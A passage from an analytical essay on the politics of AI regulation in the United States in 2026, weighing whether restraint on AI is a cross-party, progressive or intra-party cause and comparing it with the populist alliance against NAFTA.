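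Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that the leading candidates for 2028 had drawn clear dividing lines on AI by 1 December. But members of Congress who wrote in the same series were not far apart. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to provide them. Moran advised Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. If the parties compete this way, they will argue about who can make AI safe, as they argue about who can manage the economy, and neither will defend leaving it unregulated. That would not fit Carmines and Stimson's process, which requires the parties to take opposite sides.

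### Three ways to read 2026

Restraint on AI can be read as a cross-party cause. The best evidence is the bipartisan bills, the letter from Trump's allies and Florida's action against OpenAI. Polls also show Republican and Democratic voters close together on worry and regulation. Positions on state laws have shifted too, since none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state rules. But this reading relies on individual Republicans and on voters. The Republican president and Speaker both resisted new laws, and Congress passed none.

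People who think the cause is turning progressive can point to the sponsors of the ban, Trump's attack on the "Radical Left" and the Democrats preparing for 2028. Republican voters have also become friendlier to AI relative to Democrats since Trump's election, as we would expect if restraint were becoming a partisan cause. But most Democrats have not endorsed a ban. Hashim and Irwin called the Sanders–Casar bill radical, though they thought it was gaining traction, and other leading Democrats proposed oversight, liability or job programmes instead. Axios noted in September that Sanders's position did not fit the usual left–right divide.

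The real division may instead be within each party, between populists and allies of the industry. Among Republicans, Bannon and Sacks have been on opposite sides since 2025, and Hassett and Wiles disagreed in May. Among Democrats, the main dispute was over the July FRONTIER Act, which many considered unacceptable because it overrode state laws. Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Newsom signed many AI bills in September but vetoed some that unions supported, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI. When an earlier draft of Trahan and Obernolte's bill appeared in June, Steinhauser, a conservative, praised it as bipartisan but opposed its override of state laws (Roll Call, 2026). That put him on the same side as the Democrats who rejected its successor.

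The AI industry was divided over restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the testing order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Sam Altman agreed, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. That put Trump at odds with some of the executives populists accuse him of serving. Those who resisted rules were a narrower group than the industry as a whole, mainly people who believe speed matters more than caution.

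With that correction, the 2026 disputes over testing, audits and state powers are best described as divisions within each party. That description fits the ban on superintelligence less well, because the only members of Congress sponsoring a bill to enact one were on the left, while the conservatives who supported one held no office. The ban could therefore become a progressive position while milder restraint still has supporters in both parties.

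### What happened to the alliance on trade

Populists of both parties have been allies before, most clearly against free trade. In 1993 labour unions, Ralph Nader, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan and the billionaire Ross Perot, who had run for president as an independent, opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Leaders of both parties, including President Bill Clinton, supported it, and the House approved it by 234 votes to 200. The votes against came from 156 Democrats, 43 Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders.

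The opponents lost that vote but kept enough strength in Congress to block other measures. In 1998 the House refused to give Clinton "fast-track" authority, which would have let him negotiate trade deals that Congress could approve or reject but not amend. The opponents could block measures without agreeing on what should replace free trade. Unions wanted labour standards in trade agreements, while Buchanan wanted high tariffs and less immigration.

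They succeeded when a party leader took up the cause. Trump campaigned against trade deals in 2016 and withdrew from a large one, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in his first week as president. Sanders welcomed the withdrawal, and Joe Biden later kept most of Trump's tariffs on China. But the policy had become Trump's, and the partners had less and less say in it. When he imposed far broader tariffs in 2025, Senate Democrats voted to end them.

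The alliance on AI has so far followed the early part of this history. It helped defeat two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, and its members did not have to agree on a federal policy. A ban on superintelligence is harder because Congress would have to pass it, and the members would have to settle the questions on which Bannon and Sanders differ. Democrats can't pass a ban alone, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

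Each side also has a plan that could drive the other away. Sanders hopes Democratic candidates will adopt the ban for 2028. That would give it much more powerful backing, but it would also give Republicans a partisan reason to oppose it. Bannon wants Trump to act by executive order, which would give Republicans a reason to support restraint but leave Democrats little say over its terms.
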